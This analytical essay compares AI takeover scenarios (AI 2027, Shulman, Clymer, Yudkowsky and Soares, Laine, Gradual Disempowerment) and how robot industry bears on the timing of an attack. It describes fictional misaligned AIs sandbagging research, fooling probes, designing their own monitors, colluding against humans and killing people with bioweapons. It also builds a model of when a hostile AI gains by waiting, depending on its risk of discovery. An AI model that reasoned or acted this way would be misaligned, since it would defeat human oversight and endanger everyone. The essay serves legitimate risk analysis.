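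Shulman argues that once AI makes brainpower abundant, hands are the scarce part of what a human body contributes to work. Legs are useful, but wheels often do as well. Robot hands are expensive because companies make them in small numbers, partly for lack of software good enough to use them. AI could supply that software, and larger factories would follow. In the meantime, people's billions of hands could do the work.

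An inexperienced worker puts on a headset with a smartphone. The AI, which is more skilled than any human expert, sees and hears through the phone and tells the worker what to do. Even in an advanced factory, Shulman says, workers spend most of their time looking at things and deciding what to change. If only about a tenth of the work people now do is moving their hands, leaving the thinking to AI could increase a rich country's supply of manual labour about tenfold. Office workers could also do manual work, since it would now be worth more than their mental work.

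He expects a further gain in poor countries. Average world income is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn more than $100,000. He suggests that if an AI coach supplied the missing skill, typical output per worker might rise five or ten times. He calls this view naive because it ignores the time needed to build tools for all these workers.

Some skills also take physical practice. A beginner with perfect instructions still has to learn to hold a welding torch steady, and may waste a lot of metal while learning. Lee's point about the chip industry's unwritten knowledge applies here too. Coaching would probably work better for bolting parts together than for repairing a delicate machine, so the tenfold figure looks optimistic for the most skilled trades.

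The scenario also assumes that people will accept the work. An accountant who has lost her job to AI might take building work if it pays well, but she might also retire or campaign against the company that replaced her. People are used to taking orders from managers, so taking them from a phone would be a small change, but these workers would be building the machines that will replace them in manual work too.

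### From cars to robots

Shulman says car plants could make about a billion human-sized robots a year if they produced the same weight of robots as they do of cars. The industry makes over 60 million cars a year, each weighing roughly a tonne and a half. That is about 90 million tonnes in total, or 90 kilograms per robot. The car industry earns more than $2 trillion a year, compared with tens of billions for industrial robots. High-end robots cost more per kilogram than cars, but he expects much of the wage bill to disappear, because most of it pays for knowledge and judgement.

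His precedent is the Second World War, when American industry switched to military production over several years without help from AI. The government had stopped carmakers from making civilian cars, and most of the public supported the war. A robot boom could rely on profit instead, but each carmaker would have to find the switch profitable while its customers still wanted cars. Converting the whole industry at once would probably take a government order.

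Converting car plants would save a great deal of time, because they could make a billion robots in a year, while growing from 10,000 robots to a billion takes nearly 17 doublings. Shulman then imagines a robot industry ten times the size of today's car industry, or about a third of the present world economy. It would make ten billion humanoid robots a year, after which human workers would no longer matter much for physical tasks.

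Shulman estimates how fast such an industry could grow, starting with its finances. A robot that costs $50,000 and does $200,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in three months. But an industry can earn back its costs quickly and still grow slowly, because it has to reproduce its factories and supporting equipment as well as its robots. A company today might spread the cost of a factory over ten years, but an industry that doubles in one year has to build a whole new factory for that year's extra output. He estimates that this could raise capital costs tenfold.

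He weighs this against savings of tenfold or more from larger scale, better designs and replacing human thinking with AI. The two effects roughly cancel out, and he concludes that the stock of robots and factories could double in less than a year at first, and later in months. Both tenfold figures are rough guesses, and the result depends on their ratio. If the savings were only threefold, expanding at that speed would cost over three times as much as he supposes. He mentions raw materials but doesn't separately estimate how fast mines could grow. A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he discussed objections to such short doubling times and whether people would demand more safety and security.

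Patel also raised Drexler's molecular machines. Shulman would bet that technology can improve on biology in some important ways, but he preferred not to rely on this in his argument, because ordinary robots lead to many of the same conclusions.

### Whether the AI would wait

Shulman's account of the build-up is consistent with factories being built while people are in charge, while AIs secretly prepare to attack, or after AIs have won. He says the resulting industry might belong to an AI civilisation or to one that humans and AI share, depending on how well people manage the transition.

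The dependence problem gives a hostile AI a reason to delay its attack while people still do much of the building. Shulman thinks robots could be doing more physical work than people in less than a year, so on his figures this reason would soon disappear. An AI that expected to need people so briefly would lose little by waiting.

In a 2019 exchange with Shulman, Christiano said he expected AIs to win before they had a robot army able to defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to win than by a clean war. Shulman agreed that AIs might act sooner, since humanity isn't united and an AI might need only enough robots to beat some countries while others stood aside or helped it. He could imagine AIs taking over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while humans kept control of Japan's AIs and robots.

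Shulman also thought that if people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would immediately use it to make more trustworthy AI and undo much of the earlier damage. A hostile AI that waited for more factories would risk giving them time to do this. His second interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, twelve days after the first, begins with takeover by cyberattack and biological weapons, either of which an AI could use before it had many robots. An AI with few robots would still depend on human labour, so threatening to release a disease would be more useful to it than releasing one.

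Shulman didn't treat forcible takeover as certain. According to the extracts in *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, he might have put its probability at 10 per cent in the 2000s, partly because he hoped for 40 or 50 years to prepare. By 2023 he thought things were moving very rapidly.

### What later scenarios could use

Christiano and Critch gave later writers a reason why people would keep automating even when frightened, which is that whoever stops loses to a competitor or to China. Shulman showed how automation could begin with few robots, by using human workers who follow instructions through augmented-reality glasses. *AI 2027* also includes such workers.

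These writers are much less definite about when the attack would come. In Christiano's story it comes during a crisis that could happen in any year, and in Karnofsky's it comes whenever the AIs' headquarters is strong enough. Critch gives a timeline for his fast version but says little about ore or electricity. Shulman estimates numbers of robots but doesn't say how many an AI would want before it attacked people. That number might be ten million or ten billion. If the number of robots doubled every three months, growing from ten million to ten billion would take two and a half years, during which people could still shut factories down.

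## April 2025: how AI 2027 orders events and why the attack comes last

Shulman described how a robot industry might grow, but not when an AI would turn on people. Less than two years after his interview, *AI 2027* gave a date for each step. In its race ending, an AI decides against an open coup in December 2027, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and the AI launches a lethal attack on humanity in mid-2030.

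Kokotajlo and his co-authors think people lose their last realistic chance of control at the start of that period, when hardly any robots exist. The AI then waits another two and a half years before attacking. AI 2027 explains why the AI waits, and in interviews during 2025 Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed some of the authors' own reasons for writing the plot that way.

### 2027: the AI wins over the people in charge

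The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their latest AI, Agent-4, is working against them. When they add random noise to its network, it gets better at some of its alignment research, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes that read its internal activity suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover, but the probes also give false alarms, so the researchers can't prove anything.

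A whistleblower takes the memo to the *New York Times*, causing a public outcry. A committee of company managers and government officials considers stopping all use of Agent-4 but, with DeepCent only two months behind, votes six to four to carry on. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and the warning signs disappear, although the AI's goals haven't changed.

Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By November OpenBrain is running 400,000 copies of Agent-5, which has designed much of the system that monitors it. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop, and ensures that none appears. China's leader, frightened by his own safety researchers, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's managers ask the president why he would stop while he is winning, and he rejects the offer.

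By December the most powerful politicians, officials and officers can consult Agent-5 directly, and most do so for hours a day. It could plausibly carry out a coup at once, but people could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried, so it works through ordinary politics. It gives excellent advice with a slight slant, arranges favours between politicians, and breaks the rules only when it is almost certain nobody will find out.

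AI 2027 says December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. Engineers could presumably cut the power just as easily in January 2028, but the officials who would have to give the order by then rely on Agent-5 to tell them whether it is necessary. If takeover means control that humans can no longer reverse, it happens that December or soon afterwards, well before the robot economy exists.

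### 2028 to 2030: robots, a treaty and the killing

Before releasing Agent-5 to the public in mid-2028, OpenBrain produces a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe to use, showing that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests. *AI 2027* says in a footnote to its PDF edition that this safety case is true. But the safety case covers only people misusing Agent-5, and the danger comes from Agent-5's own goals.

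Only DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese AI, understands what is going on, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two AIs have different goals, but they secretly agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and promises a defence within months. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America.

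Both governments, fearing each other, set up special economic zones for the new factories, and American investors put in trillions of dollars. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI come for the high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

The AIs still need the outside world at this stage. *AI 2027* estimates that the zones' economy would take about a year to double on its own, and that trade shortens that time. A footnote adds that trade matters most early on, when the zones depend on shipments from the human economy and can take apart what it has already built. If the AIs had attacked in 2028, they would have lost their main supplier.

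In 2029 America and China agree to end their arms race. Their AIs propose a treaty under which a new AI, Consensus-1, supposedly designed to want both countries to flourish, will replace both existing AIs. Inspectors watch as each country moves its chips over to the new system. According to AI 2027, such a treaty would attract governments that don't trust each other, because cheating would be hard. If one side cheated when 30 per cent of its chips had been switched, it would have to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as everything its rival had. Once most of the chips ran the new AI, that AI would hunt down any hidden data centres. The governments therefore have to trust the AIs that designed Consensus-1 rather than each other, but Consensus-1 actually serves those AIs' goals.

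By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded and new ones open around the world. Only a few human industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy, such as those that collect disused equipment for scrap. Most people live on a generous basic income or go through the motions of their old jobs. They know that the robots could overpower them, but they become more trusting with every week that passes without an attack.

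By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and the AI Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build in areas where people live. For about three months it builds around them. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its drones kill the survivors.

### Why the AI in the story waits

In December 2027 Agent-5 holds back from attacking because it might lose. *AI 2027* adds in a footnote that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. People still have more physical power than it does, including nuclear weapons, and a risky move might let them stop it for good. If it instead started colonising space a few years late, it would lose only a "tiny sliver of the lightcone", where the lightcone is the part of the universe it could ever reach.

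If the AI loses a billionth of everything it could ever have for each year it waits, then raising its chance of success from 60 to 61 per cent would make up for a delay of more than sixteen million years, because it increases the AI's expected gain by a sixtieth. An AI that thinks this way has almost no reason to value speed in itself.

The argument works only for an AI without a deadline. An AI that only wanted to finish a particular task within a week would not care about distant galaxies. Agent-4 has reason to wait because its goals are open-ended, but AI 2027 selects those goals from several possibilities.

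Even a patient AI may have to act quickly if someone is about to replace it. OpenBrain brings out a new model every few months, and the next one might not share Agent-4's goals. Agent-4 therefore does poor work on research that would lead to its replacement, and makes sure that its successor will serve it. Once Agent-5 is in place, the threat of replacement is gone, and the remaining risk of waiting is that something else goes wrong in the meantime.

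### A simple model of waiting

A simple model can show when waiting to attack is worth the risk for the AI. The model isn't part of *AI 2027*, and its numbers are illustrative. Let S be the chance that an attack succeeds and leaves the AI able to survive. Let h be the chance, in any one month, that people expose the AI or a rival stops it, and suppose for now that either would end its plans.

An AI that attacks today succeeds with probability S. If it waits a month, it first has to get through the month, which has probability 1 − h, and then it attacks with next month's S. Waiting pays if

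next month's S × (1 − h) > today's S.

Suppose h is 2 per cent. If another month of building robots raises S from 0.60 to 0.66, waiting is worth 0.66 × 0.98, or about 0.647, which is better than 0.60. If S has already reached 0.970 and would rise only to 0.975, waiting is worth about 0.956, which is less than 0.970, so the AI does better to attack at once. Waiting eventually stops being worthwhile because each month adds less to the AI's chances as the build-up proceeds, while the monthly risk stays the same.

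The rule can give the wrong answer when progress comes in jumps. Suppose S stays at 0.60 for five months and rises to 0.80 in the sixth, when a chip factory opens. An AI that looked one month ahead would attack now, but if it looked six months ahead it would wait, because 0.80 × 0.98⁶ is about 0.71, which is more than 0.60.

To see how h affects the wait, suppose that S starts at 0.60 and that each month of building removes 15 per cent of the remaining chance of failure. S is then 0.66 after one month, 0.970 after sixteen and 0.975 after seventeen. The table shows when an AI would attack at different levels of risk. The last column allows for the chance that someone stops it before it attacks.

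| Monthly risk (h) | Months the AI waits | Chance that the attack succeeds | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 75% | 65% |
| 2% | 8 | 89% | 76% |
| 0.5% | 16 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.05% | 30 | 99.7% | 98% |

A hostile AI waits longer to attack when its position is more secure, so two years without any sign of trouble would not show that an AI is harmless, though people might conclude that it is. AI 2027 makes the same point in its story, where the long wait looks to most people in 2029 like proof that the alignment problem has been solved.

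### How the risk of waiting falls

In the story, Agent-5 reduces h by capturing the institutions that might act against it. The company still uses Agents 2, 3 and 4 to monitor Agent-5, but Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete and Agent-4 sides with Agent-5. By mid-2028 officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. The people who warned about AI are mocked because the disasters they predicted haven't happened, and some admit they were wrong. By 2030 the AI has captured government and the media so thoroughly that it can get permission for almost anything.

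The Chinese AI poses a different kind of risk because it knows what Agent-5 is doing. It could expose Agent-5, attack first or draw it into a war. The secret agreement makes this less likely, and the merger into Consensus-1 removes the danger. Suppose h is 2 per cent, and people and the rival AI each account for one percentage point. The merger removes the rival's share. If capturing the institutions then cuts the human share to a twentieth, h falls to 0.05 per cent and the AI in the table waits 30 months instead of eight.

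Thirty months is also the time between Agent-5's decision against a coup and the attack. The match is a coincidence, because a different curve for S would give a different answer. But whatever the curve, the story is plausible only if h is low. At 2 per cent a month, an AI that waited thirty months would have only about a 55 per cent chance of reaching the attack.

In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, released the same day as *AI 2027*, Patel doubted that AIs could keep such a plot secret. He said it is very hard to keep lying to people who see you every day, which is why psychopaths often get caught. He argued that somewhere in the economy, one copy would lose its connection to the others, have to make up a story by itself, and give the plot away.

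Kokotajlo replied that something like this does happen in the scenario. Researchers catch Agent-4 in 2027, but their evidence isn't conclusive, and OpenBrain applies a shallow fix and continues. He expected similar incidents later, when people would be even more afraid of China's weapons and would have built AI into much of the economy. Alexander added that people tend to explain such incidents away. He said that ten years earlier, people might have taken an AI lying to its users as proof of a serious problem, but now AIs lie often and people attribute it to how companies train them.

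So the h in the model has to be the chance that someone finds evidence, convinces the people in charge and gets them to act in time. In the story, a national newspaper prints the evidence and the committee still votes to keep using Agent-4. This is a reasonable answer to Patel, but it makes the argument depend on how badly people respond rather than how well the AI hides. If two of the six members who voted to continue had voted the other way, the committee would have stopped using Agent-4.

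Patel also asked why a million copies of an AI would unite against humanity, when theories predicting that a whole class of people would unite have so often been wrong. Kokotajlo answered that copies of one AI are far more alike than any group of humans. He acknowledged that the scenario treats the copies more or less as a single actor, but thought divided AIs could win too. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico even though he had to break off the campaign to fight a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him.

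The Spanish example is better evidence about open war than about a secret plan. Cortés's rivals could fight him without saving the Aztecs, but a faction of AIs that wanted an advantage over the others could reveal the plan to people. Divisions among the AIs might not prevent a takeover, but they would raise h and shorten how long an AI could safely wait.

### When discovery no longer matters

The model assumes that exposure ruins the AI's plans. That may be true in December 2027, when people can still switch the AI off, but not by late 2029, when the AI can respond to exposure by attacking at once.

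Let F be the AI's chance of winning after people have discovered it. Waiting a month is then worth

next month's S × (1 − h) + F × h.

Suppose waiting would raise S, the AI's chance of winning a planned attack, only from 0.970 to 0.975, and h, the chance of being exposed in the meantime, is 2 per cent. If exposure is fatal, then F, the AI's chance of winning once exposed, is zero and it should attack today. If F is 0.90, waiting is worth about 0.974, compared with 0.970 for attacking today. So an AI with a large enough robot army can keep waiting even if its secret isn't especially safe, because the robots that raise its chance of winning a planned attack also protect it if the plan comes out early.

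Consensus-1 has no rival, the political institutions are under its influence, and everyone knows that it could overpower them. AI 2027 says it waits "unusually long (by human standards)" because consolidating more power makes it more certain to succeed. But when it loses almost nothing by waiting, this reason can't explain why it ever attacks. It could always gain a little more certainty, and by delaying ten years it would still lose only a tiny part of what it could reach in space. The scenario needs some other reason for the killing to happen in 2030.

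### Enough robots, or people in the way

*AI 2027* gives different reasons for the timing of the attack in its summary and its full text. In the summary, the AI kills everyone "once a sufficient number of robots have been built", and a timeline on the same page puts the robot build-up and the weapon into a single step. In the full text, Consensus-1 acts when it finds that the remaining humans are "too much of an impediment" to its expansion. Aric Floyd, who presents the 80,000 Hours video about the scenario, follows the full text and compares humanity's fate with that of the chimpanzees people killed to build Kinshasa.

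The two versions are compatible. The AI can do without people because it has enough robots, and it kills them when it does because space is short. In the full text, though not in the summary, it has enough robots some time before it attacks. Kokotajlo told Patel that he expected AIs to become self-sufficient about a year after they began building robots, which would be around early 2029 on the story's timetable. Even if that is too early, humans are obsolete by late 2029, and the attack comes more than six months later.

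Neither version gives the number of robots that would be enough. At a constant million a month, the factories would make 18 million between the end of 2028 and mid-2030. Output keeps growing in the story, so the total must be much higher, but AI 2027 doesn't give it.

This difference affects what would delay an attack. Going by the summary, the number of robots shows how close an attack is, and limiting that number would delay it. In the full text, a limit would help only until the AI had enough robots. After that, people's survival would depend on how much the AI wanted the places where they live.

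The final attack depends more on Consensus-1's goals than on its industry. Lack of space is a rather weak motive for an AI that could expand into the rest of the solar system. Towns and cities cover only a small part of the Earth's land. Farmland covers far more, but an industry that can fill much of the ocean with factories could presumably grow food in a smaller area. Keeping humanity alive would hardly slow Consensus-1 down, but it kills people because it places almost no value on their lives and sparing them would still slow it slightly. If it cared about them even a little, it might move them somewhere and carry on building.

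### Why the authors put the robots first

In his 2025 interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that the team wrote the continuation that seemed most plausible for each new period, and that the first draft ended with disaster for humanity. The team says on its website that it wasn't trying to reach any particular ending. By this account, the team started from the AI companies of 2025 and found that the robots came before the attack, rather than starting with an extinction and working out what the AI would need for it.

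The second ending of AI 2027 supports this account. It was written by assuming a tolerable outcome and looking for the smallest change to the story that would plausibly produce one. The committee votes six to four the other way, and OpenBrain gives up part of its lead to build an AI whose reasoning people can read. Both countries still build up industry and weapons at great speed in 2028, as Kokotajlo told Patel. An AI that people could trust would build much the same factories as one that meant to kill them, so the robots are not in the story merely to make the attack possible. People in 2028 therefore couldn't tell from the factories which kind of AI they had.

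Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo how likely it was that AIs would have to build large numbers of robots to take over. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, he replied with the order in which he expected things to happen, without saying that robots would be necessary. He expected companies to automate AI research before other work, because it speeds up everything else, and to get superintelligence while most people were still doing their jobs much as they do today. AI would then have advanced faster than the physical world, and robots would be useful for whatever anyone wanted to do next because "it helps to have physical actuators."

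The uses he listed for the robots were making money, fixing roads, beating China and taking over the world. On this view, the robots come after superintelligence because software improves faster than factories do, and before the attack because everyone has a use for them, including people who have never thought about takeover.

He gave Patel a more direct reason for the attack to come later. A misaligned AI, he said, wouldn't want to kill people or go to war with them if doing so would wreck it, "because you need the humans to maintain your computers". He said the robot economy matters to the story because AIs can be more openly misaligned once they are self-sufficient, whereas the more exotic technology that comes later doesn't make a difference.

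This is the dependence problem from the AI's side, and the clearest explanation in either interview of why the AI wouldn't attack before it had a robot economy. It doesn't explain why Consensus-1 stays friendly for so long after it has one. AI 2027 attributes that delay to the AI's wish for certainty.

### The shortcuts they left out

The order of events also depends on the superintelligences in AI 2027 needing a great deal of practical experience before they can build new technology. They get it because governments and companies are already taking their advice, so thousands of factories and laboratories make their designs, test them and report what went wrong. Kokotajlo told Patel that his team had deliberately not written a story like Yudkowsky's, in which the AI gets around human industry by ordering molecules from a laboratory.

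Kokotajlo expected the AIs to learn much faster than people do. There would be about a million of them, thinking perhaps 50 or 100 times as fast as humans and getting more out of each experiment. But they would still need human hands or robots to do the experiments. Microscopic machines appear in the scenario after the ordinary robots, and Kokotajlo said it would make no difference to the plot if the microscopic machines took another hundred years.

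*AI 2027* leaves out a second shortcut, superhuman persuasion. It does not claim that a superintelligence could talk any person into anything. According to its note on persuasion, this might be possible, but it is uncertain and readers would find it hard to believe. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying, and *AI 2027* argues that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That level of skill can be enough because Agent-5 tells people what many of them already believe, that the AI is safe and China is the real danger.

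AI 2027 doesn't connect this choice with the robots, but the two are plausibly connected. An AI that could persuade anyone of anything would need a robot economy much less, because it could persuade engineers to keep repairing its power stations even after they knew what it had done. An ordinary lobbyist's skills will get a factory approved when the government already wants factories, but they won't keep people working for an AI that has begun killing their neighbours. Without either shortcut, the AI needs robots before it can safely be openly hostile.

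The claim about the typical lobbyist probably understates the skill Agent-5 needs. Agent-5 hides its motives from its makers for months, advises most of the American government at once and negotiates a false peace between two nuclear powers. A typical lobbyist might well win the argument about factories, but would be unlikely to do the rest undetected.

### What the war games could show

Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that the team ran tabletop exercises in which ten people each played a part, such as the president, the Chinese Communist Party, the head of OpenBrain or the general public. Someone played the AIs and decided whether they were misaligned. Each turn, the players said what they would do.

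Kokotajlo said that in probably most of the games there was strong demand for some kind of deal to slow things down. Leaders worried about misalignment, unemployment and each other's weapons, but either side might sign a deal and then train an AI in a hidden data centre. The treaty of 2029 looks like a response to this problem, since it offers governments an agreement that they can check. Kokotajlo doesn't say that the games inspired the treaty, so that link is an inference. He also doesn't say how often the player in charge of the AIs chose to wait for robots before attacking, which would be the most relevant result.

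Even if most of those players had waited, that would be modest evidence. People in such a game can show what they think a president would do under pressure, and AI 2027 reports that the exercises forced more concrete thinking than usual. But none of the players was a superintelligence, and a game can't test whether a factory would open on time. AI 2027 compares its task to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. It describes the moves anyway, arguing that a story that said only that the AI would find some way to win would lose much of its value.

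### If the build-up takes longer

The timetable is less certain than the order of events. By his 80,000 Hours interview later in 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence to 2029. A later start might shorten the robot build-up, because ordinary companies would have had more time to improve their robots.

Kokotajlo and Patel disagreed about how long the build-up would take once superintelligence existed. Kokotajlo asked Patel to imagine an army of superintelligences in early 2028, with a president eager to use them, and to estimate how long it would be before robots and factories could keep going if every human died. Kokotajlo guessed about a year, assuming that superintelligences could convert factories several times faster than American industry did in the Second World War. Patel said he would need to work through the numbers, but guessed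 2040.

Kokotajlo thought they agreed on the basic picture and differed only about its speed. But a slower build-up means the AI must keep its secret for longer while people can still stop it. If the risk of discovery is 2 per cent a month, the AI has about a 78 per cent chance of staying undetected for one year and about a 9 per cent chance for ten. If it had reduced the monthly risk to 0.05 per cent, its chance over ten years would be 94 per cent. A slow build-up therefore doesn't rule out the story, but the AI would have to capture the institutions around it almost completely and keep them captured through at least two American presidential elections, with few robots to protect it if it failed.

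## 2025: other scenarios and the objection that a long build-up also arms the humans

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people and AI build a robot industry together for about two years before the AI attacks. People also benefit from the build-up, and by 2029 they have cures for cancer and ageing. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asks why they wouldn't also have good defences against the disease that kills them the following year.

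His question matters most for scenarios with a long, peaceful build-up. Several other 2025 scenarios lack such a build-up, because the AI attacks while it still needs human workers or because people lose control without any attack.

### Attacks that come before the robots

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027*. His misaligned AI, U3, escapes its makers' control and provokes a war between the United States and China. It then releases biological weapons that kill most of humanity. At that point it has no robot economy, only industrial sites it prepared in secret. Human helpers work there until it has enough robots, and the surviving governments are too weak to stop it. In the end it keeps a small number of people alive in enclosed habitats. Clymer calls the story a nightmare he finds plausible,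 though he doesn't expect AI to improve as fast as it does in the story.

By attacking early, U3 gives people less time to discover its intentions, but it also kills most of the people who make chips and transformers, and can't replace them until it has robots. It could take chips from abandoned data centres, but these chips would eventually fail, and Lee's thought experiment about the chip industry suggests how hard it would be to make more. So Clymer has to assume an AI that is extremely good at rebuilding industry from what is left, whereas Kokotajlo and his co-authors have to assume one that can hide its intentions for years.

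In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a story in which the AI kills fewer people at first because it needs them. Their AI, Sable, escapes from the company that trained it and spreads to other computers, but it isn't yet clever enough to invent a replacement for human industry. It releases a disease that kills many people and leaves survivors in need of treatment. Governments and companies give AI more computing power to look for cures, and use robots to fill the jobs of the dead. The survivors keep working until machines can replace them. By then Sable is far more intelligent and no longer needs people.

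In Yudkowsky's 2008 example, the AI needed human labour for about a week. Sable needs human labour for much longer, although it also ends up with advanced molecular machines. Yudkowsky and Soares offer Sable's story as one illustration of how events might go. They are confident that a superintelligence would win, but don't claim to know how.

The disease gives people an urgent reason to automate, as the arms race with China does in *AI 2027*. But an epidemic could also make it harder to build anything. Covid-19 killed a far smaller share of the world's population and still contributed to a chip shortage that lasted about two years. Sable would have to kill enough people to create demand for robots without killing the people who know how to make them.

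### Losing control without an attack

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) has plenty of robots but no AI attack on humanity. Laine wrote it as definite guesses about how current trends might continue. In his scenario, OpenAI sells robots as household servants, delivering about 15,000 in 2029 and a million a year by late 2031. Robot production capacity roughly quadruples each year. Many office workers keep their jobs but do little except check on AIs and approve their decisions. Companies find that mass layoffs cause more trouble than they are worth, and the European Union requires human involvement in many tasks.

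Laine's AIs don't rebel, because their makers have learned to control them. By 2027 researchers know how to train a model to accept later changes to its goals, and Anthropic shares the method with OpenAI and Google. A single rogue system would also struggle to defeat the many competing companies and AIs. If the researchers were wrong about their method, the same events could lead up to an attack. An AI that recognised when it was being tested could pass without having changed its goals, much as Agent-4 keeps its goals through retraining in *AI 2027*.

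People in Laine's story gradually lose control of events even though the AIs are obedient. Thousands of people give orders and thousands of AIs carry them out, but the overall result, which nobody chose, favours whatever grows fastest. Ordinary people's safety comes to depend on how leaders see themselves. American leaders like to think of themselves as lovers of freedom, and China's Communist Party promises that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese.

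Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue more generally that people could lose control for good even if no AI ever plotted against them. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well today both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative, whatever its leaders might prefer. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need for people matters even more than voting and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

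Their argument extends the dependence problem from AIs to governments and companies. An AI has a reason not to kill human workers as long as it needs them, and a government likewise has a reason not to neglect them. A robot economy would remove both reasons, even if every robot in it did as it was told.

People might feel well off for much of the transition. In the United States, workers now receive about 60 per cent of national income. Suppose that share fell to 6 per cent while the economy grew twentyfold. Workers as a group would earn twice as much as before, but their share of total spending would fall to a tenth of what it was, and companies would have less reason to make what workers wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer afford the basics. In the same example, if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy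 thirtyfold, workers could buy less food and heating than before.

Wages would also be a poor warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while machines take over most tasks, because the remaining tasks become more valuable, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Before the collapse, people might stop training for jobs they expect to lose, and employers might stop paying to train them. The resulting shortage of skilled workers would push companies to automate sooner.

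Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to stop this even if they noticed it, because the usual ways of stopping it would weaken at the same time. Voters might ask the government to protect their jobs, but companies enriched by automation would lobby against it and pay for campaigns to change public opinion. A government that got most of its money from taxes on AI profits would have less need to listen to voters. They also find the proposed remedies inadequate, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

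*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. This is open to doubt, because people who lose their income stop buying things, and they may strike, riot or elect someone who promises to close the data centres. Any of these could interrupt investment in AI long before people became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail, but their explanation is strongest late in the process, when companies and governments no longer need most people. Resistance would have a better chance earlier on.

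The table compares these scenarios with the race ending of *AI 2027*.

| Scenario | When the attack comes | Who does the physical work afterwards | How the authors present it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Mid-2030, when the AI no longer needs people | Robots | A best guess |
| Clymer | Before there is a robot economy | Human helpers, then robots | A plausible nightmare |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A limited attack comes early, and the survivors die later | Survivors, then machines | One illustration of an outcome they expect |
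| Laine | No AI attack | People and a growing number of robots | Definite guesses from current trends |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None needed | More and more of it falls to machines | An argument about incentives, without dates |

### What people could build in the same years

Buterin objects that in *AI 2027* the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it was. He thinks this contradicts the story's own list of inventions. He finds it implausible that medicine could cure ageing by 2029 yet leave people in mid-2030 with no protection against a new infection. He leaves aside whether AI will improve as fast as the story predicts and whether a superintelligence would be hostile.

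Some of the defences he has in mind already exist in early forms. Buildings could have better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps. Sensors could alert people to an infection within hours, and machines that read genetic material from the air could detect previously unknown viruses. New treatments could strengthen the immune system against many diseases at once.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, early warnings threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system one and a half times. If the effects multiply, together they would cut spread eighteenfold (4 × 3 × 1.5). Epidemiologists measure spread by how many people each patient infects in a population without immunity. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, the usual figure is 12 to 18. Dividing by eighteen brings that down to one or less, where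 an outbreak stops growing. His more cautious estimate of a tenfold cut would not be enough, since each measles patient would still infect between 1.2 and 1.8 others.

The result also depends on how many people have the equipment. Suppose each measure covers only half of all infections. Clean air, which prevents three-quarters of the infections it covers, then reduces the total by a factor of only 1.6. The warnings reduce it by a factor of 1.5 and the immune boost by 1.2. Together, the three measures cut the spread by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 18, and a disease like measles would still spread fast.

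So the plan needs nearly everyone to take part. Buterin agrees that this would be unrealistic in the slow-moving world of 2025. But in *AI 2027* the strongest AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels by 2030, and he argues that the second-strongest could surely install lamps and filters in that time. A robot economy could also make them locally, without long supply chains. He acknowledges that these measures wouldn't stop some of the story's weapons, such as tiny drones, but he doesn't think those weapons could win as suddenly and completely.

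He lists three conditions that would have to hold. Local authorities, human or AI, would have to run their own security, and Consensus-1, the AI that carries out the attack, must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody prepares.

On hacking, Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run. An attacker needs to find a bug in a program, but a company with an equally good AI could look for bugs before releasing it. He expects some bugs to survive in software that doesn't matter much, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He cites a downward trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but the trend comes from a survey by a chatbot and is weak evidence. His better argument is based on the 100 million superintelligent copies in *AI 2027*, which think 2,400 times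 as fast as a human. If all of them together couldn't write secure code, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario describes.

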